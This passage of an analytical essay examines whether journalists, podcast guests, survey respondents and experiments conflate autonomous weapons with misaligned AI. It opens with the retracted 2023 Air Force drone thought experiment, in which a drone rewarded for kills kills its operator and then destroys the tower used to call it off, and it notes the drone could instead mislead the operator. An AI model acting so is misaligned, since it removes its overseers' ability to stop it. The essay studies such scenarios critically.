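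A more famous case came in May 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, Hamilton described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone searched for anti-aircraft missile sites and earned points for destroying them. A human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes told the drone not to attack, so it killed the operator. Engineers then trained it with a penalty for killing the operator, and it instead destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to call off its attacks.

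The story spread around the world on 1 June. Vice's headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". An Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation had taken place, and on 2 June the society added a correction to its summary. Hamilton now said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the test and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

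The false claim that a test had taken place came from Hamilton's talk as the society reported it, so headline writers don't deserve most of the blame. Vice's headline included the word "simulated" and matched what the society had published. The science fiction reference also came from the society, whose summary told the story under a heading about whether Skynet was already here. Vice added "goes rogue", which suggests that the drone is rebelling, when in the story it is only collecting points.

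The thought experiment is about misalignment. Like the hypothetical drone that ignored an abort, this drone is rewarded only for destroying targets, so the operator becomes an obstacle. The penalty for killing the operator rules out one way around that obstacle, but the drone still has a reason to get around it, so it turns to the tower. The story is also about loss of control, because the drone removes the only means of stopping it. It does not involve misuse, since nobody wanted the operator dead.

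The story has less to do with the usual case against autonomous weapons, because this drone had a human supervisor for every strike. The supervision failed because of its design. The story makes sense only if the operator's "no" stops the drone and silence lets it fire. If the drone needed a "yes" before each attack, killing the operator would stop it from earning points. Engineers could remove that incentive by requiring a "yes", but the misalignment would remain in a less violent form, since the drone might then gain by showing the operator misleading evidence about its targets.

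Someone who argued from the original headline that armed AI had already begun to disobey would be relying on a false premise. This mistake differs from conflation, because the story would have been relevant evidence about disobedient machines if it had been true. The corrected story is still a good illustration of how a badly chosen reward can turn a machine against its supervisor, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens. The correction shows only that the Air Force ran no such test, which leaves open whether such behaviour is possible.

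### Weapons and misalignment in six countries' news

Newer research uses language models to read whole articles, rather than relying on search terms alone. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the drone story. They used 40 search terms, including "autonomous weapon" and "weapons system", to collect 31,252 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o then identified the articles that described effects of AI and summarised each harmful effect in a sentence, producing 36,793 summaries of harms from 12,385 articles.

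The model then put each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. On a test set of 300 harms, its labels closely matched the researchers', with an average score of 0.90 out of 1.

The categories separate weapons from misalignment. Lethal autonomous weapons come under "malicious actors and misuse", in the same subcategory as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones come under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". A third category, "human-computer interaction", includes the "loss of human agency and autonomy", which happens when people hand over important decisions to AI. Here "autonomy" is something people lose, a third meaning besides the two that already cause confusion in arguments about weapons.

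Across the whole sample, 33% of the articles reported at least one harm from malicious actors or misuse, 19% reported a safety failure or limitation, and 9% reported a harm from human-computer interaction. The share reporting misuse ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia. Australian outlets covered safety failures least, in 14% of articles, and Israeli outlets covered them most, in 21%.

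The categories are too broad to show that the press worries more about weapons and criminals than about misaligned machines. "Malicious actors and misuse" also covers propaganda, surveillance, fraud and plagiarism, and the examples that Allaham and colleagues quote from American outlets are mostly about politics. Misuse was the leading category in right-leaning outlets, where it appeared in 43% of articles, including complaints about the government using AI to push a leftist agenda. Left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread extremist content, and only a very few of their articles mentioned AI giving terrorists advice about biological weapons. None of the quoted examples mentions autonomous weapons.

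The safety category is just as mixed, with "AI safety" referring to different problems in different outlets. Left-leaning outlets used it mostly for systems that did not work well enough, such as a ChatGPT with crude guardrails that users could easily break. Right-leaning outlets used it more often for AI becoming capable enough to wipe out humanity or escape its control.

Some of the boundaries would be hard for any coder to apply. Classing autonomous weapons under malicious actors implies that their users are malicious, but an army may use them lawfully against enemy tanks. A drone that mistakes an aid truck for a supply truck fits better under safety, which includes systems that perform unreliably. Safety also has a subcategory for dangerous capabilities, including weapons development, that could cause harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunctions. GPT-4o had to choose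 one category for each harm, so it could have put a sentence about a drone killing its operator under malicious actors because a weapon was involved, or under safety because the drone disobeyed.

Allaham and colleagues were not trying to measure conflation, and their published totals are not enough to work out how often journalists conflate the two problems. Since many of the articles mention several harms, a researcher could use the same data to count how often autonomous weapons and misalignment appear in the same article. The researcher would still have to read those articles to find out whether the writer used one problem as evidence for the other or merely listed both.

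The sample also has gaps. The researchers could download only about a sixth of the articles they had identified from established news sites, partly because of paywalls, and almost two-thirds of the articles in the final sample are American. The percentages therefore describe freely available news in English better than what people in India or Israel read.

### How debaters classify weapons

Long interviews show more of a speaker's reasoning than news stories do. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analyses the Lex Fridman podcast, on which scientists, executives and other public figures talk about AI, often for two or three hours. The researchers used a group of language models to break guests' arguments into conclusions and supporting premises. The 2026 revision covers almost all of the first 493 episodes and contains 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.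 Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

Guests on this podcast said little about autonomous weapons. The models labeled each conclusion with one to three topics, for a total of 3,215 labels. "Autonomous weapons and military escalation" was used 36 times, while alignment and control was used 324 times, nine times as often, and existential risk 209 times.

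Weapons also came up in arguments about extinction. Truong and colleagues sorted these arguments under five questions, including whether the risk is "human misuse — or autonomous AI agency". Eight speakers said the danger to civilisation comes from misuse, not autonomous AI. In the researchers' summary, these speakers hold that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, and that harms such as manipulation, surveillance and weapons come from human decisions.

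This argument mentions weapons in order to dismiss misalignment, but it doesn't conflate the two because it connects them with a claim that AI systems have no independent agency. The whole argument depends on that claim. If it is true, misalignment is not much of a threat whether or not anyone builds weapons. People's misuse of weapons would not make misaligned systems safe if the claim were false.

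Five other speakers argued that climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict are more credible threats than an AI takeover and should come first. This argument about priorities treats the problems as competing for attention. Ranking the threats is legitimate as long as the speaker gives reasons to think a takeover is unlikely and doesn't rely on wars being more familiar.

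Among the pessimists, one speaker's argument looks like conflation, at least in summary. The speaker points out that robotics companies deny making weapons while accepting military contracts, predicts that armies will increasingly use robots to kill, and concludes that building such robots helps to build the means of humanity's destruction. The summary doesn't explain how robots that kill for armies would come to kill everyone. They might escalate a war, fall into the hands of a tyrant or escape control, and each possibility would need a different argument. The speaker may have made such an argument in the interview without the models extracting it.

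Truong and colleagues classified that argument as human misuse. They put four speakers' predictions of a hostile uprising, like those of Skynet or Frankenstein's monster, under a separate question about whether engineers can align and control AI. This sensibly puts armed robots that obey their owners in a different debate from those that attack them. But the categories "misuse" and "autonomous AI agency" still leave no good place for an autonomous weapon used by a law-abiding army, because its use may involve neither.

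Other speakers discussed several threats together without confusing them. In a 2024 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that people were exaggerating the dangers of rogue superintelligence, AI-designed bioweapons and mass persuasion, and he gave a separate reason for each. He said superintelligence would arrive gradually, giving engineers time to add guardrails. Chatbots offered would-be bioweapon makers little that a search engine did not, and could not replace laboratory expertise. Personal AI assistants would filter out manipulative messages much as spam filters do. Any of these claims may be wrong, but a critic can reject the one about bioweapons and still accept the one about superintelligence.

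The study also gives some indication of how much confusion over terms contributes to the wider dispute. The researchers paired optimists with pessimists on existential risk and looked for where their reasoning first diverged. On average, about 40% of these divergences were disagreements about causes, such as whether greater intelligence brings a drive for power, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 4% were about definitions. The guests mostly disagree about how AI will behave, so agreeing on definitions would not settle their dispute.

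The figure for definitions probably understates the confusion. The models compared arguments from separate interviews and could identify a clash of definitions only where both speakers had stated or clearly implied one. A guest who switches from discussing control over a weapon's targets to discussing control over a machine that doesn't follow instructions has usually not defined "control".

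## Do members of the public tell the problems apart?

On average, people accept many military uses of AI but are less comfortable with weapons that kill without human involvement. It is much less clear whether they distinguish those weapons from AI that escapes human control, because pollsters rarely ask about loss of control on its own. Many ask only how worried people are about AI in general, or combine several fears into one score.

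### Six military uses in nine countries

The most detailed evidence comes from an online survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran between late January and early March 2026, covering 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used the survey to test whether people see military AI mainly as a kind of AI, as killing by machine, or as an instrument of military power.

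Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three do not directly involve killing: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three that do are identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention", which makes it an autonomous weapon.

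The table gives average ratings for three of the uses and average agreement with two statements, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Satellite images | Air-strike targets | Autonomous weapon | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 | 5.60 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 | 5.03 |
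| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 | 5.54 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 | 5.59 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 | 5.65 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 | 4.85 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 | 5.40 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 | 4.89 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 | 5.33 |

People in all nine countries rated the autonomous weapon lowest, though sometimes not by much. Germans rated it 0.65 points below the system that only suggests attacks, while in Taiwan the gap was 0.22 points. The weapon also divided people more than any other use in every country. Small differences between countries mean little, because people in different places may use the scale differently.

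Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. The error matters for interpreting the autonomous weapon's scores. Britain's 3.89 is above 3.5 but below 4, and the paper describes it as below the midpoint. Germany's 4.15 looks like mild approval if the midpoint is 3.5, but is close to neutral if it is 4.

Spaniards agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control (6.09), yet on average they rated a weapon that does so as fairly appropriate (4.87). The wording may explain part of the discrepancy. The item describes a defence system, and "enemy units" could mean tanks or drones as easily as soldiers. Some respondents may also have assumed that a commander who switches the system on is in control of it. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they described a defensive system, and expect that principled objections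 would matter more if the weapon were offensive.

The share of respondents who chose "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of the uses. The averages leave out everyone who rated none, so they probably overstate public acceptance a little.

### Which attitudes go with support?

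Jungherr and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much support varies with each attitude among people who are alike in their other attitudes, age, gender, education and country. They first ran it on average support for all six uses. They later ran it on support for the autonomous weapon alone, which they had not planned to do before collecting the data.

| Attitude (each on a scale from 1 to 7) | Change in support for all six uses | Change in support for the autonomous weapon |
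|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Hawkishness (readiness to use military force) | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Perceived risks of AI | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 | −0.13 |

The first figure means that someone who scores one point higher on AI's benefits typically scores 0.45 points higher on support for military AI. The figure for principled opposition, −0.01, is too small to distinguish from zero, so people who think it is immoral to let machines kill were no more hostile than others to military AI as a whole.

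Respondents were more hostile to the autonomous weapon. When the researchers put the attitudes on the same scale, perceived benefits predicted support for the six uses about thirty times as strongly as principled opposition did, but only about four times as strongly for the autonomous weapon.

This pattern is sensible, because an objection to machines that decide whom to kill is no reason to object to software that finds safe evacuation routes. Most objectors seem to have distinguished between the two. Campaigners and journalists may have made "killer robots" the best-known image of military AI, but that has not led these nine publics to oppose all its other uses.

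Views about civilian AI were much more closely tied to views about autonomous weapons. People who expected AI to bring benefits were considerably more willing to accept a weapon that kills by itself, although none of the questions about benefits mentioned war. Those questions covered economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters, and help with threats to humanity's survival. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with "smart toasters" might matter more than fear of killer robots.

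That could be a kind of conflation, if people reason that AI useful in an office must also be fit for a battlefield. It could also reflect a general liking for new technology, or trust in the people who build it. The survey measured all the attitudes at the same time, so it cannot show which of them, if any, caused the others.

### Why would people who fear AI support its military use?

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The link was slightly stronger for the autonomous weapon than for the six uses together.

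The researchers offer three possible explanations but say their data cannot settle which is right. People who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it because they expect enemies to use it. Some respondents may call AI risky mainly because they think it is powerful and important, which is compatible with wanting an army to use it. Or people who know more about AI may see more of both its benefits and its dangers.

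Some respondents may also agree with most of what they read in a questionnaire. In Taiwan, respondents on average agreed both that military force is never justified (5.48) and that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31). Someone who tends to choose high numbers will appear to see great benefits and great risks in AI, and great merit in military AI. Ipsos removed some respondents who gave the same answer throughout a block of questions, but this would not exclude people with a milder tendency to agree.

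The measure of risk is a bigger obstacle to studying conflation. It averages agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, that people risk "losing control over our lives" as AI makes more decisions, that parties will use AI to manipulate voters, and that unchecked AI could pose existential threats to humanity. The second sounds like loss of control, but someone could agree with it while thinking of software that rejects loan applications exactly as the bank intended. The third describes misuse. The fourth doesn't specify how AI would threaten humanity, and none of the four mentions weapons.

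The statement about existential threats drew more agreement than the other three in seven of the nine countries, but the combined score gives it no more weight than the one about unemployment. The small positive link with support for military AI could therefore come from people who worry about their jobs and also want a strong army, while people who fear extinction might tend to oppose it.

The regression compares people with equal moral objections to lethal autonomy, so even its result for the autonomous weapon does not mean that people who fear AI like such weapons more than everyone else does. If fear of a machine takeover leads someone to object to autonomous weapons on principle, the regression attributes that person's low rating to the objection, not to the fear.

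### What "concerned about AI" leaves out

A single question about concern can hide how much opinion varies between particular uses of AI. In a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 American adults, reported in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. When asked, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?", 51% were opposed and 36% in favour. On military surveillance "for security purposes", they split almost evenly, with 45% for and 44% against.

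| | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | Support AI selecting military targets | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 80% | 36% | 51% |
| Born 1997–2008 | 78% | 24% | 69% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 82% | 49% | 40% |
| Republicans | 78% | 56% | 27% |
| Democrats | 89% | 20% | 72% |

The youngest adults and the baby boomers were about equally concerned about AI, but they took opposite sides on the question about targets. Democrats and Republicans also took opposite sides, although Democrats were more worried about AI in general. Citing the 80% as evidence that Americans oppose AI weapons would misrepresent most Republicans.

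The question about targets is also ambiguous. It does not specify whether a person approves each strike, so it covers both software that recommends targets to officers and weapons that attack alone. American respondents to Ipsos had given the use of AI to "identify potential targets for future air strikes" an average of 4.85, on the favourable side of neutral. The wording may account for some of the difference, since "select" suggests a decision and "identify" suggests advice. The timing may also have contributed, because Quinnipiac asked after the Pentagon's public dispute with the AI company Anthropic had drawn attention to the subject.

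Averaging in academic surveys often obscures such differences. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how concerned they were about eight possible results of AI, including fake photos and audio in an election, scams, lost jobs, biased policing, robots that care for the elderly, and robots that become "sentient or conscious". Almost 40% were extremely concerned about election fakes and another 18% very concerned, while fewer than 30% were very or extremely concerned about robot carers.

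For much of their analysis, Palm and colleagues combined the eight answers into a single score. They justified this with a statistic called alpha, which measures how closely answers to different questions go together. Theirs was 0.87, close to the maximum of 1. A high alpha shows that people who worry about one thing on the list tend to worry about the rest, but not that their worries are about the same problem. People who fear burglary may also fear fire, even though the two require different precautions.

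The combined score can show that women were more concerned than men, or religious people more than others, but not what they were more concerned about. It is also a weak measure of concern about misalignment, because the closest item is about robots becoming conscious. A conscious robot could be perfectly obedient, and a system can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious. The list doesn't include autonomous weapons.

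### Extinction by unspecified means

Pollsters generally ask whether AI might end humanity without asking how, so polls about extinction are a poor measure of fear of misaligned AI. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult US citizens to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war came first with 55%, while 26% chose a pandemic and 16% chose "Robots / artificial intelligence".

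That label combines a machine that has a body with software that may not. It also overlaps with the other answers. Someone who expects an AI system to start a nuclear war could tick either box or both, as could someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with a chatbot. The 16% therefore doesn't measure the share of Americans who fear misalignment, and the results don't show whether the true share is higher or lower.

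The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of human extinction risks, asked 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The question was open-ended, to avoid suggesting AI to people who would not have thought of it. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 24% named AI or something similar, up from 7% in December 2022. The author calls the method rough and trusts the trend more than the 24%. "Robots" and "computers" counted as AI, so a respondent thinking of an army's killer robots would have been counted the same as one who feared a superintelligence.

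In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% of all the voters polled put AI among their two most important issues. The title describes this as indifference. Some of the 27% may instead have agreed with an alarming statement without having any particular chain of events in mind. A follow-up question about how extinction would happen could have distinguished them from voters who expected it but were indifferent.

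The same vagueness affects experts' estimates when journalists quote them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for both people turning powerful AI into a weapon and systems escaping human control. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate in physics, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. A voter who hears this learns how worried Hinton is, but not which of these dangers to worry about.

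### Asking about one problem at a time

People mention many different dangers when they can answer in their own words. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) identified 86 distinct fears among a sample of the American public and grouped them into five themes. One theme, irresponsible use, combined problems that respondents had kept separate, including crime, unauthorised surveillance, exploitation by companies and governments, and AI's energy consumption.

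Surveys of specialists have the same difficulty. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses 3,718 answers from AI researchers who were asked what worried them most. Nearly a quarter mentioned "malicious use", "misuse", "overuse" or "uncritical use". Those terms cover both terrorism and a student's excessive trust in a chatbot, which have few remedies in common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, groups autonomous weapons with malware and chemical, biological and nuclear arms under one risk, "Weapons & Cyberattacks". An expert who rates that risk as severe might be thinking only of engineered viruses.

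Polls can ask more specific questions. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked American voters about both loss of control and misuse. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that voters of both parties and all ages wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. A separate question was about government tests of whether new models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks (AI Policy Institute, 2026).

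The separation is useful, but "human control" easily attracts support because few people would choose a powerful machine that nobody can switch off. A respondent could picture either a runaway chatbot or an armed drone, so the answers show that voters want control but not which systems they think might escape it.

The questionnaire for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer to isolating misalignment. It defines "AI system" as "the behavior of the AI system alone", not the intentions of its developers or operators. One statement suggests that future systems may develop in harmful ways and that people may be unable to control the harm. Respondents who follow the definition have to leave out harm that criminals or generals intend, but the statement still covers accidents as well as systems with their own goals.

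Concrete stories may help people tell the problems apart better than definitions do. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans short scenarios about an invented chatbot, based on real incidents. Their scheme treats malicious use and the failure of safety guardrails as different faults. Participants named a wider range of risks than the team had expected from earlier research. They readily noticed faults in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that began with its developers, such as improper data collection. People may therefore miss misalignment too, since it also begins in development and may not show in an ordinary answer.

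Studies rarely ask such careful questions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. The largest group, 99 publications, dealt with AI in general, although the review found that people's attitudes depend heavily on what the AI is for. Almost none of the empirical studies covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Researchers have therefore collected much evidence about trust in AI but very little about what people think a misaligned system would do.

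### Detecting conflation in a poll

Conflation is a fault in reasoning, and polls mostly record conclusions, so they are weak evidence of whether people conflate the two problems. A woman who tells a pollster that she opposes autonomous weapons and fears that AI will escape human control may have separate reasons for each view. She may connect them because she expects armies to give weapons to systems nobody can reliably align. Or she may have seen *The Terminator* and never considered that a drone can kill the wrong people while doing exactly what it was programmed to do. The poll would record the same answers in all three cases.

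A difference between two answers does not rule out conflation either. The Ipsos respondents distinguished an autonomous weapon from software that reads satellite images, but some may have disliked the weapon because they imagined it turning on its owners. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether people found lethal autonomy immoral, but not what they expected such a weapon to do.

A better test would ask the same people about each problem separately and then about remedies. For example, pollsters could ask whether a treaty against autonomous weapons would make an AI system in a bank or a laboratory less likely to resist being switched off, and then ask those who said yes to explain why. Respondents who could give no reason, or who talked only about drones, would be conflating the problems. Those who argued that the treaty would slow the development of dangerous general-purpose systems might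 be mistaken, but they would have given a reason that connects the two problems.

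## Does talk of killer robots or extinction change what people think?

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show whether a message changes people's minds. If researchers randomly choose which participants see it, they can attribute later differences between the groups to the message.

Researchers have used this method to test two common accusations. Opponents of a weapons ban accuse campaigners of frightening the public with the name "killer robots". Critics of the AI industry say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. The experiments give little support to either accusation, though they don't rule out modest effects.

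### "Killer robots" or "autonomous weapons"

In 2013, as the campaign against autonomous weapons was starting, a Forbes writer accused Human Rights Watch of scare tactics. Charli Carpenter, who also interviewed campaigners about their choice of words, pointed out that the accusation made sense only if the term "killer robots" frightened people more than a duller name would.

Carpenter tested the idea that year on 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. Half answered a question in dry military language about letting "weapons" make targeting decisions, and half answered one about "lethal robots". Carpenter then asked whether they supported a campaign against the weapons, calling it either the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

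The wording made almost no difference to either answer. A majority opposed the weapons whatever Carpenter called them, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had.

Carpenter's survey is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. When opinion is split roughly in half, chance can easily produce a gap of six percentage points between two groups of 500. A survey of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about nine points. If the name "killer robots" turned 4% of Americans against the weapons, the survey would probably not have detected it.

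Both versions of the question described machines choosing targets, which may have been alarming enough that the name added little. The name might matter more to people who read only a headline. The name could also have frightened some people and made others take the subject less seriously, so that the two reactions cancelled out in the average.

### Reminders of science fiction

Kevin Young and Carpenter tested the influence of films more directly in a study published in 2018. As they explain in Good Authority, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half got it afterwards. Young and Carpenter again varied the name of the weapons.

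Across the whole sample, neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they got the list first. Only a few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

The link between heavy viewing and opposition is hard to interpret because people choose their own films. Whatever draws someone to science fiction might also make them wary of military robots. The effect of the reminder on heavy viewers is better evidence, since Young and Carpenter assigned the reminder at random. But it depends on a small part of the sample. If a tenth of the respondents were heavy viewers, about 50 of them would have seen the reminder and about 50 would not, and chance could produce a gap of almost 20 points between the two groups.

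The reminder was also mild. Most American adults already knew about the Terminator, so the experiment measured only the added effect of a list of titles after decades of popular culture. It had no group of Americans who had grown up without such films, so it can't support Young and Carpenter's suggestion that popular culture may have little effect on attitudes to foreign policy in general.

### When the weapons seem useful

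Opinion moves much more when researchers change what people believe the weapons can do. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question. Among those given no further information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among those who read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives.

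Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons, citing the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that invokes the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. In reply, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience.

Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons and none to dislike them. Carpenter argued that Horowitz would have complained if a survey had first described weapons that went haywire or turned on their masters. Carpenter also thought the results had no bearing on conscience, which is about what people think is right, not what they would accept for a military advantage.

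Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that the experiment was designed to test whether context changes opinion, not to measure conscience. Some participants had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Horowitz left out a version describing them as less effective because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed them, and expected that such a version would increase opposition. Horowitz also criticized Carpenter's neutral question for mixing views about autonomy with views about weapons, since a pacifist would oppose an autonomous weapon simply because it is a weapon.

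In a comment under a shorter version of Horowitz's reply, Carpenter objected to the conclusion Horowitz had drawn from this survey experiment, not to survey experiments in general. That seems right. Horowitz showed that many people will accept the weapons if they save soldiers' lives, but people can accept something for that reason and still think it is wrong. Testing the version Carpenter had described, in which the weapons turn on their masters, would have brought misalignment into the experiment, but neither researcher did so.

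*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later study, tested one practical fear about autonomous weapons, that they will hit the wrong people. In June 2022, it asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could strike a suspected training camp with a drone flown by a human pilot or one that chose its own target. Only 7% of respondents given no information about errors preferred the autonomous drone.

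Other participants learned how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents. When the two drones were equally accurate, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which implies that about 13% chose it. When the autonomous drone was modestly more accurate, the odds rose another tenfold, so roughly 60% chose it. A much bigger advantage in accuracy raised that share only slightly, so a sizeable minority wanted a human pilot even if that meant more civilian deaths.

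Pessimism about the technology seems to explain much of the 7%. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who got no figures guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37% for the piloted one. Many participants in the main experiment wrote that a person would be better at telling civilians from fighters. One preferred the piloted drone because it was less likely to "perform unexpected actions", which could describe either a malfunction or misalignment.

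These results count against the idea that people oppose the weapons mainly because they expect a robot rebellion. Someone who thought the drone might turn on its owners would have little reason to be reassured by its record of identifying civilians. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference, although most people in another of the study's surveys thought it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes.

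Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a similar experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

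Some objections to autonomous weapons are probably more stable than others. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) sort people by the strength of their moral convictions about the weapons and by whether they object to the weapons' nature or to their results. Better sensors might win over someone who objects because civilians will die, but they won't win over someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill. Horowitz and Maxey found in two large American surveys that moral conviction was common and that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Campaigners whose arguments rely on the weapons' errors may therefore lose some support if the weapons improve.

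### The case that extinction talk distracts

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give one of the fullest versions of the distraction claim in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The four AI researchers, one of them a Google vice-president, were responding to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. They object to making extinction risk a global priority, though they don't rule it out and want some research on it to continue.

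They argue that resources are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have only so much money, and people tend to focus on whatever others are discussing. Time spent on a rogue superintelligence is therefore taken from surveillance, disinformation, effects on workers and "military misuse of AI". They also warn that rules written for superintelligence may be wrong for other problems. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might slow the development of an uncontrollable system but make monopolies harder to prevent.

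Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but gets little funding because it is unlikely. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also unlikely, so their argument that talk of extinction is a distraction partly depends on a probability the two sides dispute. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten could accept their point about scarce attention and still reach the opposite conclusion.

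The same complaint became common again in autumn 2026, as company leaders issued new warnings. Ball (2026) makes it in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argues that the companies exaggerate their systems' powers and want to regulate themselves.

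Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) applies the complaint to weapons. Its interviewer, Nick French, reminds readers alarmed by predictions of an AI apocalypse that AI is already killing people in war, and cites a Russian drone that had killed three Ukrainian civilians. His guest, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons but was not sure that this drone counted as fully autonomous. It was built to home in on propane tanks, but somebody had chosen a petrol station and fired it in that direction. Sparrow noted that Israel's Harpy had long been able to do something similar.

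Deaths in Ukraine are a good reason to pay attention to weapons whatever happens with superintelligence, so French's reminder does not conflate the two. Someone who used those deaths to argue that worries about superintelligence are unfounded would be conflating them.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, answers the charge that companies warn of extinction to draw attention away from harms such as plagiarism and water use. He points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. This is a good reply to the accusation of bad faith, but warnings can distract people from other harms even when they are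 sincere.

Swoboda and colleagues look for evidence that the warnings have the effects critics describe, such as more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. They find no evidence that the warnings increased investment, and suggest that the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the objection holds regardless, because the fact that investment and worry both rose after 2022 doesn't show that one caused the other.

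### Testing distraction with headlines

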